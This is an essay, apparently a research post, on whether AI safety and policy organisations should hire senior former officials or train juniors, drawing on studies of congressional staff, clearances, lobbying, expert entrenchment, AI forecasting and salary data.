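A good idea for a law can fail because nobody knew which committee to approach or when to offer an amendment. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) tested whether experienced staff prevent this by matching the employment records of House staff with what happened to the bills members sponsored. They scored each member on how many bills reached each stage from introduction to law, giving more credit for important bills and setting the average score at 1. They followed the same members over time so that a member who was always keen on legislating wouldn't distort the result.

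Five more years of experience for a member's longest-serving legislative aide was associated with a 17% higher score, though the uncertainty is wide, from 5% to 29%. The increase was 36% for committee chairs and 14% for other members. For chairs, three more years of experience for the top aide was associated with roughly one more major law.

The size, total experience and cost of a member's legislative staff had no clear effect on average. Crosson and colleagues concluded that members who can't keep a veteran can't make up for it by hiring more inexperienced people. This is the closest these studies come to directly comparing one official with several graduates, and it favours the official.

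New members were an exception to the finding about total experience. For first-term members, five more years of experience across the whole legislative staff was associated with a score about 11% higher, but the benefit had faded by the third term. If this is because staff fill gaps in the member's own knowledge, a policy group whose leaders have never worked in government would gain more from hiring a veteran than a group of former officials would.

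Following the same members over time doesn't fully rule out the possibility that keen legislators simply hire better staff, though Crosson and colleagues thought it did. A member who decides to push a big bill this year may recruit a veteran to help, and the bill might have advanced without one. Another study, *Exit Strategy*, found that members were more productive when they employed aides who later became lobbyists, especially in the aides' last term before leaving. Aides who want a lobbying job have a reason to show off their skills then, so a veteran's measured effect may partly come from ambition.

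Years in Congress bring contacts as well as procedural knowledge, and the scores can't separate the effects of the two. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) found that staff have substantial effects of their own on how productive legislators are and even on what policies they prefer. Offices that had shared staff came to resemble each other in effectiveness. Staff evidently take something useful with them when they change offices, whether know-how, contacts or both.

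But most of the people doing the work are new to it. The average House member in Crosson and colleagues' data had between five and six legislative aides with about 12 years of congressional service among them, or roughly two years each. In 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had seven years of experience, and fewer than a quarter of members employed anyone with ten. Many of the others were young and had been in the job for only months or a few years. These figures are more than a decade old and cover members' personal offices, not the committee staff who handle much of the detailed drafting.

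High turnover makes veterans rare, which may be why they are worth so much. It also means the aide who reads a policy group's memo is often about as inexperienced as the graduate who wrote it. A newcomer doesn't need a famous name to get a meeting at that level, and some campaigners have approached lawmakers directly without an introduction. Someone who takes a job in Congress after university could be the most experienced legislative aide in an average office by about age 30. Reaching that point is quick for a career in government but still takes more than twice as long as a three-year window.

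### Clearances and federal hiring

Unlike contacts and experience, a clearance has no substitute. Even an AI expert can't read a classified assessment of another country's AI programme without one.

People can't apply for a US clearance on their own. A government agency or a contractor doing classified work has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interviews, and an agency then decides whether the person is eligible. It may grant temporary access while the investigation continues.

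*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which covers much intelligence material, can take from six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get clearances, which rules out a large share of the AI experts who work in the United States. The rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others, particularly in Silicon Valley.

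When a cleared official leaves for a nonprofit, they lose access to classified material and must still keep secret what they already know. Under the traditional rule, they can often avoid a completely new investigation if they return to cleared work within about two years. Their clearance would therefore be of little use to a group that drafts bills and comments on public proposals. It matters much more to an organisation that does classified research for the government or wants its people to take government jobs.

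Seniority doesn't shorten the wait for a clearance. A professor with thirty years in machine learning and no clearance has to go through the same process as a new graduate, and may wait longer if they have more foreign contacts to check. A 26-year-old who has just left military intelligence may already be eligible. Clearances come with a particular kind of job rather than with a long career, contrary to premise 2 of the argument for senior hires.

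LawAI's main subject was what would happen if the government suddenly needed outside AI experts, for example because someone had stolen a powerful model or an AI agent was spreading across computer networks. Most people with the right technical knowledge work outside government, and even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Each route also has its own restriction:

- Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost of their salaries, but they can't borrow from AI companies.
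- They can appoint private-sector experts and consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do.
- Under what is known as Schedule A, they can appoint people to a wider range of work, but with no way to share the cost of their pay.

Many candidates from AI companies also own shares or options that create conflicts of interest. An agency can make a recruit a "special government employee", who faces looser ethics rules and may keep an outside salary. The agency must expect the person to work no more than 130 days in a year, so the arrangement suits a crisis but not a permanent post.

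If hiring takes six months and a Top Secret clearance takes another year, a recruit who can't start without the clearance has only half of a three-year window left. LawAI's most ambitious proposal was a reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance, and train together. A cheaper one was to sign open-ended contracts before a crisis. These contracts take several months or more to set up, but an agency can then order specific work within weeks, or a month or two at most. Both proposals would get the slow steps done before a crisis, when delays do less harm, so the work has to start early even if the crisis is a long way off.

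### How contacts lose value

Connections can lose their value quickly, as they did for the lobbyists who lost a quarter of their revenue. A change of the party in power has a similar effect on a larger scale. Bertrand and colleagues found that Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans also controlled Congress. The advantage shrank when Democrats held either the presidency or Congress. Any three-year window includes at least one congressional election, so an organisation with contacts in only one party risks those contacts becoming less valuable.

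Connections also fade when people stop using them. Bertrand and colleagues checked the pairs of lobbyists and former bosses studied by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues against their own data on lobbyists' campaign donations. About 60% of the pairs did not appear in the donation data, and the lobbyists in those pairs were less likely to work on the subjects their old boss handled. One explanation Bertrand and colleagues offered was that the relationships had lapsed.

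In the worked example, the senior hire does 0.84 units of useful work per unit of money, and a trainee overtakes them after about 3.8 years. If the senior hire lost 24% of their output from the first day because their main contact had just left office, their figure would fall to 0.64 and the trainee would overtake them after about 2.7 years. Over three years, the trainee would then be slightly better value, at 0.69. If the contact left halfway through the senior hire's time in the job, the senior hire's figure would be about 0.74, still above the trainee's. This is only a rough guide because it treats lobbying revenue as useful work, but it suggests that an organisation should consider whether a senior hire's contacts will still be in office in two years, as well as whether they are there now.

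The law further limits how soon the official in the example can use their contacts. For a year after leaving, senior US officials generally may not contact their old department to influence it on someone else's behalf. LawAI notes that former employees are also permanently banned from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research programme, if they took a substantial part in it and the government has a stake in it. They can usually still advise their new colleagues in private and talk to people elsewhere in government. An official who left two years ago faces fewer restrictions, but more of their contacts will have moved on.

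Ties to a department may also be worth less than ties to Congress. The political scientists Egerod and McCrain studied lobbying firms after one of their own lobbyists left to work in government. The firm's revenue rose by 36%, or about $320,000 a year, and connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to agencies. An organisation can therefore gain contacts when its staff leave, without hiring anyone senior. For a policy group, training a junior who then takes a job in Congress might be a partial success even if they never work for the group again. But the people in the study were already lobbyists, and a recent graduate in a junior government job would presumably be a less useful contact.

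### Dean Ball at the White House

Someone can get far in government without a long career there. Dean Ball spent only a few months in government in 2025, as senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. He had worked at think tanks and universities, and he got into government by writing about AI policy rather than by rising through the civil service.

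In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after he left, Ball described learning on the job how the White House worked. He had expected to need a promotion to a grander title, but found that nobody cared. He asked people who had worked in the office under every administration since Bill Clinton's second term what had made them effective, and he visited the agencies in person on the advice of an earlier Statecraft guest. The office has no budget to hand out and cannot give agencies orders. Ball thought people gained influence there when others wanted them in the room because they would say something useful, especially on a subject as unfamiliar as AI.

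Ball found ways around his inexperience. Agencies usually comment on a whole draft, which can take months. Ball instead sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, and ran 20 to 40 small consultations at once. Before sending out a proposal, he used AI to simulate objections officials might raise. By late April the draft was about 75% of the way to its final form, and he spent most of the next two and a half months persuading agencies to support it.

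Other people supplied much of the authority. The president had ordered the plan, and Ball's boss, Michael Kratsios, had been the government's chief technology officer during Trump's first term. The president, the vice-president and five cabinet secretaries took part in the launch. Ball was also lucky because a reorganisation of the National Security Council in May moved much of its AI work to him.

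Ball got a senior AI post without long government service, but that doesn't mean a graduate could have done the job. He had done most of the research for the plan before he joined, and he thought the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas because everyone there works to very short deadlines. He also had to convince interviewers that he would be loyal to the president's agenda and could predict the president's views. The administration would probably not have hired an equally knowledgeable person with different politics, and the previous administration might not have hired Ball.

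Carrying out the plan required people with different experience. It recommended that the intelligence agencies monitor the abilities of Chinese AI companies, but Ball said his technical knowledge was not much help in getting the agencies to do so. He had barely worked with them and had not built trust there. He advised the office to look for people experienced in working with the agencies, and gave this need as one of his reasons for leaving.

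## Whether experts adapt when the rules change

The people Ball recommended for working with the intelligence agencies would have spent years learning how those agencies operate. If AI changes how governments and companies behave, some of that knowledge will go out of date, and people who have relied on it for decades may be slow to notice.

### How expertise can make people rigid

*Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Erik Dane, 2010) calls this problem cognitive entrenchment and defines it as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". A schema is organised knowledge about a type of situation. A legislative aide's schema for a committee hearing might cover who speaks first, which questions are for show and what usually happens to the bill afterwards.

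As people become experts, their schemas grow larger, more detailed, more accurate and more interconnected. Dane thought that experts' frequent use of their schemas also helped to make them stable. This stability is usually an advantage, because the expert recognises the situation and knows what to do. But if something basic has changed, the expert may act on a resemblance to past situations that no longer matters. Because the parts of a schema are connected, correcting one belief can also mean correcting many others.

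Dane argued that experts could avoid entrenchment, because it depended on their working conditions and where they directed their attention as well as on how expert they were. Working in a dynamic environment, where changes in the work keep forcing people to revise what they know, should reduce it, and so should spending time on tasks outside the field. On this view, a former official who has handled several very different crises, or moved from trade to health, should adapt better than one who administered the same licence for twenty years.

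An employer could use both conditions as rough guides, but Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, noted that nobody had yet tested either one or measured cognitive entrenchment in organisations. Phan and Ngu (2021), in *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, argue that entrenchment can also be efficient, because sticking to a familiar method saves mental effort. If most of a job is the same as before, that efficiency is a large part of what an employer gets from a veteran.

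### Bridge players and tax accountants

The best-known experiment behind the idea used the card game bridge. In 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play against a computer so that the researchers could alter the game. Some changes affected only how the game looked, while others affected the rules on which players base their strategy. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes one version with a different bidding procedure.

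Sternberg (2006) recalls in *The Nature of Creativity* that surface changes to a game hurt both experts and novices slightly, and both soon recovered. Deep changes hurt the experts more at first, but they later recovered. Sternberg attributed this to experts making more use of the game's underlying structure, so they have more to rethink when it changes.

The experts' play fell further below its usual standard than the novices' did, but the experts still played the altered game better. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) mention this in *Inflexibility of Experts* and also object to the experiment's design. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. The experiment therefore shows how well skill carries over to a related activity, which is slightly different from whether experts are rigid in their own.

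Whether the loss is temporary matters a good deal to a policy group. In the worked example with a three-year window, the senior hire does 0.84 units of useful work per unit of money and the trainee 0.69. The search for the senior hire takes six months, which leaves them two and a half years in the job. If they worked at half their normal rate for the first six months because they had to unlearn old habits, their figure would fall to about 0.76, still above the trainee's. A permanent loss of a little more than a sixth of their normal rate would make the two equal. The bridge experts' recovery therefore supports the case for senior hires, although recovering at a card game takes much less time than recovering in a career.

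A study of tax accountants is closer to policy work. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. In the first of three experiments, participants read a decided case and then worked on a tax problem. For some, the case was analogous to the problem, so they could apply its reasoning. Both students and practitioners made little use of that reasoning, and experience made no difference.

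In the other two experiments, Marchant and colleagues encouraged participants to think about the case in a way that would be useful for the problem, or gave them several cases instead of one. With this help, the students applied more of what they had read, but the experts unexpectedly applied less. The drop came from the most experienced practitioners, who already had a well-practised rule for such problems. The help seems to have brought that rule to mind and so made them less likely to use what they had read. Less experienced practitioners benefited from the help, as the researchers had predicted.

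Later accounts simplify this result. Wiley, for instance, writes that expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply what they had just read about a tax law disqualifying certain standard business deductions. This fairly describes the last two experiments but not the first, in which the experts did no worse than the students. The results somewhat support hiring mid-career people, since the less experienced professionals had useful knowledge and could still take in something that conflicted with it.

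### When the familiar answer is good enough

Bilalić and colleagues avoided the problem of inventing a new game by testing chess players on ordinary chess. Each position had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Many experts settled for the familiar solution. When it was present, they solved problems only as well as players three standard deviations weaker. But stronger experts were less affected, so if chess is any guide, more expertise can reduce this effect.

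In an earlier chess study by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, only 11% of players' answers were the best ones when the familiar solution was available. A matched group saw similar positions in which Saariluoma had moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the best solution 69% of the time. Saariluoma concluded that the best solution was not too difficult for such players, and that the familiar one had kept them from finding it. In a later experiment, where the familiar move was an outright blunder, all of the experts avoided it.

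If policy experts behave similarly, they are most likely to miss the need for a new approach when the old one still partly works. A former official would probably notice if a regulator had no legal power over AI companies. They might be slower to notice a problem if the regulator had that power but took nine months to finish an assessment, while companies released new models every few months.

These are laboratory puzzles, but *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) examines a real rule change in a game that people were already playing seriously. StarCraft 2 is a strategy video game in which players run an economy and command an army in real time. In March 2013 its developer released an expansion with seven new types of unit, which made many existing strategies less effective. The researchers analysed 81,655 games by 107 players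 with a wide range of experience.

Players of all levels coped well with the expansion, and experience made no clear difference. Switching to a different "race" is a larger change, a bit like playing chess with a new set of pieces, and more experienced players seemed to adapt to it slightly better. The main measure was how fast players acted after turning their attention to a new part of the game, so the results are only weak evidence about whether they chose good strategies.

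Dane's theory predicts less entrenchment among people who are used to frequent changes. The difference between the two results fits this prediction, since StarCraft 2 changes often and the rules of bridge hardly change at all. This is only suggestive, because nobody has given both groups the same test. Research on whether expertise makes people rigid or flexible is contradictory overall, as *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving* also notes.

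Some experts' rigidity may have more to do with reputation than with how they think. Trinh argues that experts feel pressure to look confident and consistent because people may take a change of mind as a sign of incompetence, so they avoid asking for advice or trying things they might fail at. In her small sample of healthcare professionals, concern with proving oneself explained part of the link between expertise and inflexibility. Among those who rated themselves as humble, colleagues saw the more expert people as more flexible, though the data can't show that humility caused the flexibility. In hiring, a former official with a public record on technology policy has more to lose by reversing a position than a graduate with no record, and an employer can ask former colleagues whether the official has ever reversed one.

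### How well specialists predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a different skill, which is judging how fast AI will change and how dangerous it might be. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other threats to humanity made forecasts and spent several months trying to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to close the gap.

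Nobody can score those estimates yet, but by 2025 the institute could score some of the shorter-term ones. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached it that July. Across that question and three about standard AI tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

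So knowledge of the field helped, but not enough to make the specialists good at predicting it. The superforecasters may have made larger errors because they usually start from how often similar things have happened before. That method works well for elections and wars, but its forecasts are too cautious when progress suddenly speeds up. This may be similar to the bridge experts' problem.

Across questions on all subjects, including climate and nuclear weapons, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who did better on the short-term questions didn't hold noticeably different views about extinction from those who did worse. An organisation therefore can't use somebody's record of forecasting AI test scores to decide whether their fear of catastrophe is justified. Many more of the specialists than the superforecasters had attended effective altruism events,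 so some of the disagreement about risk may reflect their social circles rather than their expertise.

In 2025 the institute began repeatedly surveying a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and people who work on AI policy. Forecasts have been broadly similar across these groups, including between policy people and those with technical training. Todd's comparison showed that most of the panel also expected slower progress on software tasks than AI has made.

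An employer should probably assume that a senior recruit, like most other people, will underestimate AI. The remedy is to keep staff up to date, which costs little compared with a salary. But the forecasts don't show how quickly people change their plans after learning that they were wrong, which matters more to a policy group than the original error.

### Thinking style and years of experience

Political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to found the Forecasting Research Institute, had earlier spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them for the probability of events such as a government falling or a country going to war, and later checked the results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that many of them did little better than chance. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision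 Making* places Tetlock among the researchers who are sceptical of expert judgement, in contrast to psychologists such as Gary Klein, who is more positive about what experts can do.

Years of experience, a doctorate and access to classified information each made almost no difference to forecasting accuracy in Tetlock's study. This gives employers little reason to expect better predictions from someone with a security clearance. Thinking style mattered much more. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehog" for people who explained most events with one big idea and "fox" for those who combined many smaller ones. Foxes were quicker to admit mistakes and made better forecasts. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away almost any evidence against their views.

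This doesn't favour recent graduates, however. Tetlock also tested undergraduates after giving them short briefings on the countries in question, and they did worse than the experts. People seem to need a certain amount of knowledge, after which more years add little and thinking style matters more. The group choosing between the former official and several graduates might get better judgement from a fox with eight years of experience than from either. Forecasting is only part of the job, though, and a hedgehog who knows every member of a committee can still get a bill through it.

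### Newcomers' fixed ideas

People can become fixed in a way of thinking long before they are experts. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, which they could all solve by the same long method. He later gave them a puzzle that needed a simpler method. Bilalić and colleagues report that 64% of these people failed to solve it, compared with 5% of a group who had skipped the first five puzzles.

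A newcomer to AI governance may learn the subject from a single reading list and a fellowship whose members and mentors mostly agree with one another. They can pick up assumptions about which companies are responsible, which policies are hopeless and when AI will arrive, without seeing them tested. For example, the 2025 strategy for university groups based its training plans on one forecaster's dates, which turned out to be too early. Interviews with experienced applicants and employers suggest that some organisations also screen for familiarity with the community, which would tend to bring in people with the same assumptions.

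Newcomers have an advantage because they have built less of a career on their beliefs. But a young person whose friends and job prospects all come from one community may find it as hard to disagree in public as a former official does.

Some people hold the opposite stereotype. A former public health official with more than 20 years of experience, mostly in government, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about trying to move into AI safety. Several people had told the official that former government employees were a poor fit for AI because they were "too rigid and rule-bound". The official accepted that this might be true of some government offices but not of public health, where staff often have to decide how to handle completely new problems without enough information or resources.

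This is one person's account, and people's descriptions of their own flexibility aren't very reliable. Still, the account fits Dane's theory better than the stereotype does. Someone who has worked through several disease outbreaks has had to throw out plans as new evidence came in, which is about as dynamic as government work gets. The comments the official reported weren't about a particular type of role, so they were presumably judgements of government employees in general. An employer would learn more by asking candidates when they last had to abandon a standard procedure and what they did instead.

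### What carries over to AI policy

None of these experiments tested people who make or influence policy. The bridge players faced a computer under fixed rules, while policy experts deal with other people and can sometimes change the rules. Officials may also have colleagues who notice their mistakes. So the results suggest what to look out for, but they can't show how large the effect would be in policy work.

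The difference between surface and deep changes is probably the most useful idea here. For someone who knows how Congress works, an AI bill is mostly a surface change. The vocabulary is new, but a committee still has to take the bill up, its members still have to answer to their voters, and an amendment that arrives after the deadline is still too late. Knowledge of procedure should carry over almost completely, and so should most negotiating skills, such as working out what the other side can accept and giving an opponent a way to back down without embarrassment.

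People also learn these skills from fairly quick feedback. A lobbyist who miscounts the votes for an amendment finds out on the day of the vote, and after a hundred votes the lobbyist's intuition is somewhat reliable. A veteran may feel just as sure about whether a licensing system would prevent an AI catastrophe, even though nobody has been able to test that judgment repeatedly.

Procedure can also change deeply if AI alters how governments work. For example, veterans know how long an agency normally takes to comment on a draft, but that knowledge may become less useful once the agency's staff use AI to read and answer drafts. Ball's many small consultations were an early sign that a newcomer could find a faster route, although he relied on veterans' advice to learn how the White House worked.

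Experience is most likely to mislead people when they compare AI with earlier technologies. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, a law review article, argues that the similarities people notice when drawing legal analogies depend on their knowledge and training. An arms control negotiator may therefore see AI as similar to nuclear weapons, while a former drug regulator may see it as similar to a new medicine. Each comparison is partly right, which makes it harder to give up, like the familiar solutions in the chess problems.

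Nuclear inspectors can count warheads and track enriched uranium, but an AI model is a set of files, and someone who steals a copy leaves the original in place. The computer chips needed to train large models are physical, so a negotiator's experience of inspections could still help with those. The drug regulator is right that companies should test a product before selling it and report harm afterwards. But an approved drug stays the same chemical, while a company can change a model after release and its customers can connect it to tools the tests didn't include.

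Giving a veteran more examples to read may not correct their favourite analogy. In the tax experiments, extra cases made the most experienced practitioners less likely to apply what they had read. It would probably help more to have a technically trained colleague, who could well be junior, go through the veteran's proposal and point out where the comparison fails.

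## What senior people cost and why posts stay empty

An organisation can pair a veteran with a technically trained junior only if it can hire the veteran. In 2026 many AI safety organisations said experienced people were hard to find. Yet these same organisations received hundreds of applications for a single job, some from people with decades of experience, and left posts unfilled for months.

The worked example assumed that a senior hire takes six months to find and costs 2.5 times as much as a trainee. Evidence from employers, applicants and job adverts gives a rough check on both figures.

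### Hundreds of applicants for one post

AI safety employers struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff, in two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, cited in 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026). Policy experience is also hard to find, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a survey of 38 people who run organisations in the field.

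Two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed both sides of this job market in 2026. They first approached about 20 organisations, mostly in governance and field-building, and got seven interviews and one written answer. In a follow-up, they spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and to seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience, in fields including government, law, technology and consulting.

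One organisation in the sequel received 670 applications for a single post running special projects. A hiring manager said that rounds routinely produced at least 20 people who looked qualified to go further. One senior applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two written tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews and a work trial. Seven of the applicants thought employers were very cautious, and some described organisations that openly preferred an empty post to a risky hire.

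The employers had reasons for caution. AI has made it easy to write a plausible application, and one recruiter found when phoning applicants that some couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. Most of the applicants came forward after reading the first article, so people who were having trouble are probably overrepresented. The interviewers had the same trouble, and they didn't separate applicants who had found jobs from those still looking. Many of the jobs were in operations or management and had little to do with influencing governments.

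In the first set of interviews, nearly everyone said or implied that organisations usually filled operations and management posts through someone they already knew. Some employers pay for referrals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, offers outsiders $3,000 in its *Policy Analyst* job advert for referring a successful candidate for a director or vice-president post, and $1,500 for any other post.

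### The shortage of mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations needed. Because mentors are scarce, organisations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and most of those people are senior. Juniors then have few places to learn, which keeps the supply of future mentors small.

The shortage also makes employers rely more on personal references. If an organisation has little time to supervise anyone, a hiring mistake does more damage, so it prefers someone a trusted colleague has worked with. An official with an excellent reputation in the Treasury may know nobody whose recommendation the organisation can judge.

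Organisations might get more mentoring out of the people they have by dividing the work between them. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research managers as a substantial bottleneck but says they often don't need to be great researchers. Former project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they have some familiarity with the research. Similarly, a policy group could ask a former congressional chief of staff to manage its juniors while a technical colleague checks what the juniors write about AI.

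Mentoring capacity changes the value of a senior hire in the worked example. Suppose the group has no mentors to spare, so it can take on three trainees only if it hires the official. All four start on the same day, and each trainee uses a tenth of the official's time. Over three years, they would do about 8.1 units of useful work, compared with 5.25 for the official alone, but they would do less per unit of money (0.59 units instead of 0.84). Over five years, they would do about twice as much as the official alone, at almost the same value for money (0.78). A group with plenty of money and few good senior candidates might reasonably take on the trainees even if it expects to have only three years.

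The people MATS Research interviewed expected AI to make senior staff more valuable. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system has produced badly designed code and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the code and have to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge what was worth doing.

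This evidence is about programming, and policy work may differ. Checking a memo against the rules of the House is easier to learn than software design, though a junior analyst could still miss an error in an AI-written memo, such as a proposal addressed to a committee with no power over the subject. The interviewees were also making predictions. A reader asked whether the predictions in a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, and was told that nobody had formally checked.

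### How much government experience a policy post needs

MATS Research reported that the main gap for governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a regulation gets made. Interviewees thought people couldn't learn much of this from reading, because it includes things like political timing and working with opponents. But only a few of the 23 interviews were about governance.

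As a remedy, they suggested placing people inside congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which is a way of training newcomers. The 38 leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey also set a lower bar than "policy experience" might suggest. According to the charity's summary, one to three years is plenty for someone to start having an impact. Relevant experience could include building relationships, understanding legislation, answering public consultations and legal work.

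When an organisation says it can't find people with policy experience, it may be looking for someone who has spent two years in a congressional office, not a former official with twenty years' experience. The field could ease a shortage of more junior people by training them, even within three years, but it can't produce a twenty-year veteran in that time.

There is very little public evidence about what policy organisations need. In April 2026, a newcomer four months into the field collected every post and document they could find from the previous three years about AI safety hiring. They found almost nothing on the current needs of policy and governance organisations, and the most thorough public account dated from 2023. Unpublished information suggested shortages of experienced political operators and of people who understand both policy and the technology.

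The same review counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, and the reviewer guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year. At least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. Across the field, the reviewer found a decent supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior people to supervise them. Employers looking for senior operations staff tended to find committed juniors or experienced people who didn't share the organisation's aims. The reviewer was less certain about policy than about any other part of the field.

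Job adverts give a better idea of how many senior posts there are. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Only 349 were for leadership roles, identified by words such as "director" or "head" in the title. Of those, 118 called for policy skills, or about 40 a year across nonprofits, companies, governments and universities.

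The true number is certainly higher, because organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them. But even five times as many, 200 a year, would be few compared with the number of experienced people who leave the US government. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law’s Government Hire Surge Under Trump Tests Profit Pools* (2026) reports that in 2025 the country's 200 largest law firms alone hired more than 1,100 lawyers from federal agencies and the White House, about twice as many as the year before. Some had lost their jobs in President Trump's cuts and others didn't want to work for him. Most presumably knew little about AI, but they knew how government works.

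### How quickly experienced people learn about AI

Whether these people are suitable depends on how long they need to learn about AI. Several of the organisation staff in the first interview study said that a competent senior professional could learn enough within weeks for most operations and management jobs. One said that an organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and that the recruit had learned enough within weeks and had made the organisation much more efficient.

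A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted this. The commenter thought that a newcomer to the field could learn that fast only with a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and that people who claimed otherwise probably had low standards. The commenter also warned that it is easy to reduce other people's views of the problem to a few bullet points and wrongly think you have understood them. The interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, but another thought such a person could acquire the background in only weeks.

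80,000 Hours says employers often insist on prior knowledge because senior staff have to make decisions that a normal charity or start-up wouldn't face. For example, an organisation that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years may sensibly spend money faster, take more public risks or turn down a prestigious partner. Employers also want people who will fit a culture built on shared aims, and their staff are too busy to train anyone. The charity says requirements are usually lower for well-defined jobs, such as building an IT system.

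Employers want proof that a candidate makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. 80,000 Hours calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A graduate can get a reference by spending a summer on a fellowship, which someone with a demanding job and two children may not be able to do.

People in this dispute may have different levels of knowledge in mind. A former official could probably learn the main arguments, the names of the companies and the contents of the current bills in a few weeks. Judging which of those bills would reduce the risk is harder, and people who have worked on AI for years still disagree about it. A few weeks may therefore be enough preparation for lobbying for a bill that colleagues have chosen, but not for choosing the bill. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to learn to do either.

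AI companies appear to value political experience over subject expertise when they recruit lobbyists. Anthropic's advert for *External Affairs, US Federal*, a role working with Senate Republicans, requires established relationships in the Senate and a record of winning policy fights, while experience of technology policy is only an advantage. For its *Head of U.S. Federal Government Relations*, Anthropic asks for at least 15 years of experience and describes the ideal candidate as a strategist, not a subject expert. A company with hundreds of AI researchers can supply the expertise itself, but a policy group with ten staff would find that harder.

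### What junior and senior people earn

The table below lists adverts for jobs in Washington, nearly all from 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation requires its policy analyst to have a bachelor's degree and prefers two or three years of experience. Its *Policy Communications Manager* is a more senior post. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* helps run recruitment at a research organisation, and the post would suit someone one to three years into a first job. The AI Policy Network's *Director of Government Affairs* (2026) is a mid-career post lobbying the House of Representatives.

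The example of a senior nonprofit salary comes from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which listed a chief of staff post for Coefficient Giving's work on US policy. Besides its two lobbying jobs, Anthropic advertised *Policy Planning & Operations, US Federal*, a post organising the lobbying team's systems and logistics. The last column compares the midpoint of each salary range with the midpoint of the policy analyst's range.

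| Job | Employer | Advertised salary | Compared with the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analyst | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $80,000–$100,000 | 1.0 |
| Policy communications manager | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $115,000–$135,000 | 1.4 |
| Hiring associate | GovAI | $120,000–$136,000 | 1.4 |
| Director of government affairs | AI Policy Network | $140,000–$180,000 | 1.8 |
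| Chief of staff, US policy | Coefficient Giving | $164,500–$255,500 | 2.3 |
| Federal planning and operations | Anthropic | $230,000 | 2.6 |
| Lobbyist for Senate Republicans | Anthropic | $265,000–$295,000 | 3.1 |
| Head of federal government relations | Anthropic | $345,000–$460,000 | 4.5 |

GovAI also offers £74,000 to £85,000 for its London job. Junior pay varies considerably among nonprofits, which a single ratio doesn't show. The figures also exclude benefits, and Anthropic adds company shares to the salary of its head of government relations.

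A senior person at a nonprofit costs about two to two and a half times as much as a junior analyst, so the ratio of 2.5 in the worked example was slightly too high for most of these posts. At the chief of staff's ratio of 2.3, a trainee overtakes the senior hire in output per unit of money after about 4.2 years, compared with 3.8 in that example. At the mid-career director's ratio of 1.8, this takes about 6.1 years, if the director is as productive as a senior hire.

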